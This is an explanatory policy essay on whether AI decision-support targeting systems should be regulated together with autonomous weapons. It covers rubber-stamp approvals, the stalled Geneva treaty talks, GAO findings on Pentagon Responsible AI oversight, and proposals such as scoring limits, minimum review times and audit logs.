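The case for regulating decision-support systems together with autonomous weapons rests on the purpose of human control, which is to have a person judge whether an attack is lawful. An officer can hardly do that in 20 seconds without looking at the intelligence. If he approves nearly every name the software recommends, the software has in effect chosen the targets, and the people on the list are no safer than if an autonomous weapon had selected them.

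Regulating only autonomous weapons would also make the rules easy to evade. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. An army bound by that ban could not launch a drone that attacks anyone who matches a profile, but it could use the same profile to produce a list of names, have someone approve each one, and send ordinary aircraft to attack them.

Many organisations accept that human control can be nominal when a person approves an attack quickly. ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that someone who attacks solely on a system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Droege, gave the UN Security Council a similar warning. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the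 campaign group Article 36, says that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons both threaten a body of law built around human decisions. But all of them propose separate measures for the two.

Blanchard and Bruun list discussing decision-support systems and autonomous weapons in the same talks as one of three options for governments. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing how people supervise autonomous weapons, and could apply that experience to decision-support systems immediately.

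However, much of a treaty on autonomous weapons would not suit decision-support systems. The ICRC wants limits on an autonomous weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks, and a way for users to deactivate it. Most of these have no obvious equivalent for a program that produces a list of targets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that errors also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack that person unless something stops it, while a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Rules for decision support therefore have to protect the user's ability to question the output.

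### Separate rules

Supporters of separate rules do not necessarily want weaker ones. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a treaty. For decision support, Human Rights Watch joins Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Guyot and Moyes likewise want governments to halt AI target recommendations until international rules exist. The ICRC also wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but for decision support it has only published 16 preliminary recommendations and left open whether new law is necessary.

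One reason to regulate decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons is that decision support covers so much, including supply planning, maps, damage estimates and systems that score people. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging particular systems instead of military AI as a whole, and treats intelligence processing, target nomination and autonomous weapons separately. A treaty clause strict enough for a system like Lavender could be absurd when applied to a digital map, and loosening it to suit the map would leave people targeted in their homes unprotected.

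The weapons talks have also mostly avoided specifying a technology, and some definitions of autonomous weapons even include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun worry that such talks would neglect problems particular to AI, such as the mass collection of personal data. A new forum could address these problems, but setting it up would take time and money, and a system like the Patriot might fall under two conflicting sets of rules.

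Another argument against including decision support is that it would stall a weapons treaty. This argument is weaker now because the talks have stalled without it. Blanchard had already described the debate as at an impasse in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, before governments met in November 2026. Still, the talks work by consensus, and a proposal to restrict software that American and Israeli forces use every day would give more governments a reason to object.

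### Existing law

The third position is that current law is enough, because commanders must obey it whatever tools they use. American policy is close to this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Pentagon strategy documents emphasise that AI supports personnel and that military leaders remain responsible for decisions. The Pentagon also resists limits beyond the law. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free of usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Such policies are the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

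Existing law may restrict these systems more than its critics assume. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot choose a method that leaves little time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. By that argument, the 20-second approval may already be unlawful, because the man was at home and posed no immediate threat, and only the army's own demand for targets made the officer hurry.

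It is difficult to hold anyone responsible for an AI-assisted strike. Developers choose the training examples, a commander sets the score threshold, an officer sees a name, and a pilot sees coordinates. Each could claim to have reasonably relied on someone else. Blanchard and Bruun describe this "many hands" problem for autonomous weapons and expect decisions to be similarly hard to trace through decision-support software.

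It is also unclear whether governments must review such software before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The ICRC argues that this requirement covers software that influences how forces use weapons, but as of mid-2025 governments had not systematically addressed the question.

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computer models when judging proportionality can displace human judgment and make civilian harm seem normal. Commanders could remain legally responsible for these decisions while doing less and less of the thinking behind them.

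### The Geneva talks and other international efforts

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its group of governmental experts, set up in 2016, produced a draft report in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and would require human judgment, testing and traceability. The ICRC considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

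The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). More than 100 governments wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian. After an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, the conference agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists blamed the United States as well.

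Governments now have until 2028. Even the treaty that the seven countries wanted would probably not have covered the case of the man in the house, because the experts' mandate is limited to autonomous weapons.

Other international efforts do cover decision support, but only through discussion and voluntary commitments. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for governments' views. The UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises their replies. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, names decision support for the use of force as one of three pressing areas. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

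Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in 2023. That year the Netherlands launched a global commission, GC REAIM, which published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025), and the United States separately issued a political declaration. The 2024 summit produced a "Blueprint for Action". Human Rights Watch credits these initiatives with raising awareness, but criticises their abstract language about "responsibility", which could obscure what the law already requires.

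The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not restrict an army that uses AI to choose whom to bomb based on personal profiles, even though it forbids police to use AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a similar profile.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

Existing law can be enough only if armed forces have people who make sure their software complies with it. A Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025 asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the Pentagon's approach, which it calls Responsible AI. GAO published its findings on 14 October 2026.

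*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month. The military services and defence agencies do much of the implementation themselves, so the three staff did not have to supervise all 378 uses, but they had little capacity to help.

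Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds, from the GAO report, that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during the gap. Also in August 2025, the Pentagon moved the AI office down its hierarchy, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering.

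GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The projects included automatic target recognition, but ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, and the findings do not link any weakness to a particular strike.

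The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's role and to address the staffing shortage, but it may not act on them quickly. It had partly agreed to an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and GAO still listed that recommendation as open in September 2025.

### Four proposals applied to one strike

**Limits on person-scoring** would affect the strike most directly, but their effect depends on their wording. The ICRC says that a system's output must not be the sole basis for a legal assessment. The officer could claim to have met that standard because he also listened to the man's voice, although this established only the man's sex. Guyot and Moyes would forbid AI as the "primary basis" for such decisions, which is harder to evade. The ICRC reaches a similar result by also requiring users to check the output against all other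 reasonably available intelligence.

A complete ban on scoring would be difficult to define, since even sorting phones by their calls to known militants is a kind of scoring. A narrower rule could let a score determine whose file an analyst reads first, but forbid anyone to approve an attack without evidence that the software had not used. The officer had no such evidence, so under this rule he could not have approved the man as a target. The army would also have to spare some real militants.

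Guyot and Moyes add that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems. Such a right might work against a company that supplies data, but an army is unlikely to seek consent before intercepting an enemy's calls.

Minimum review times would mainly limit the number of strikes. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers working 12-hour days can approve 21,600 names a day. At 30 minutes per name, they can approve 240. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing some steps to leave time for thought, but does not specify how many minutes. The rule would need an exception for urgent threats, such as a crew about to fire a rocket, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to apply it too broadly. Extra time would not help an officer who only reread the same phone records.

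Outsiders could use published error rates to estimate how many people on a target list were there by mistake, but not to determine whether a particular person was. The rates would also depend on the army's definition of a militant, so an outside inspector would be better suited to produce them.

**Audit logs** would have let an investigator see that the officer had approved the man as a target in 20 seconds without opening the intelligence, and ask who had told him to work that way, though they would not have stopped the bomb. Officers might learn to open documents without reading them, but thousands of hurried approvals would be hard to disguise. Someone independent would need the power to read the logs, since an army can withhold them, as the Pentagon has withheld its report on Minab. Review times and limits on scoring would depend on these records, because without them nobody could check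 whether the officer had waited 30 minutes or looked at anything besides the score.
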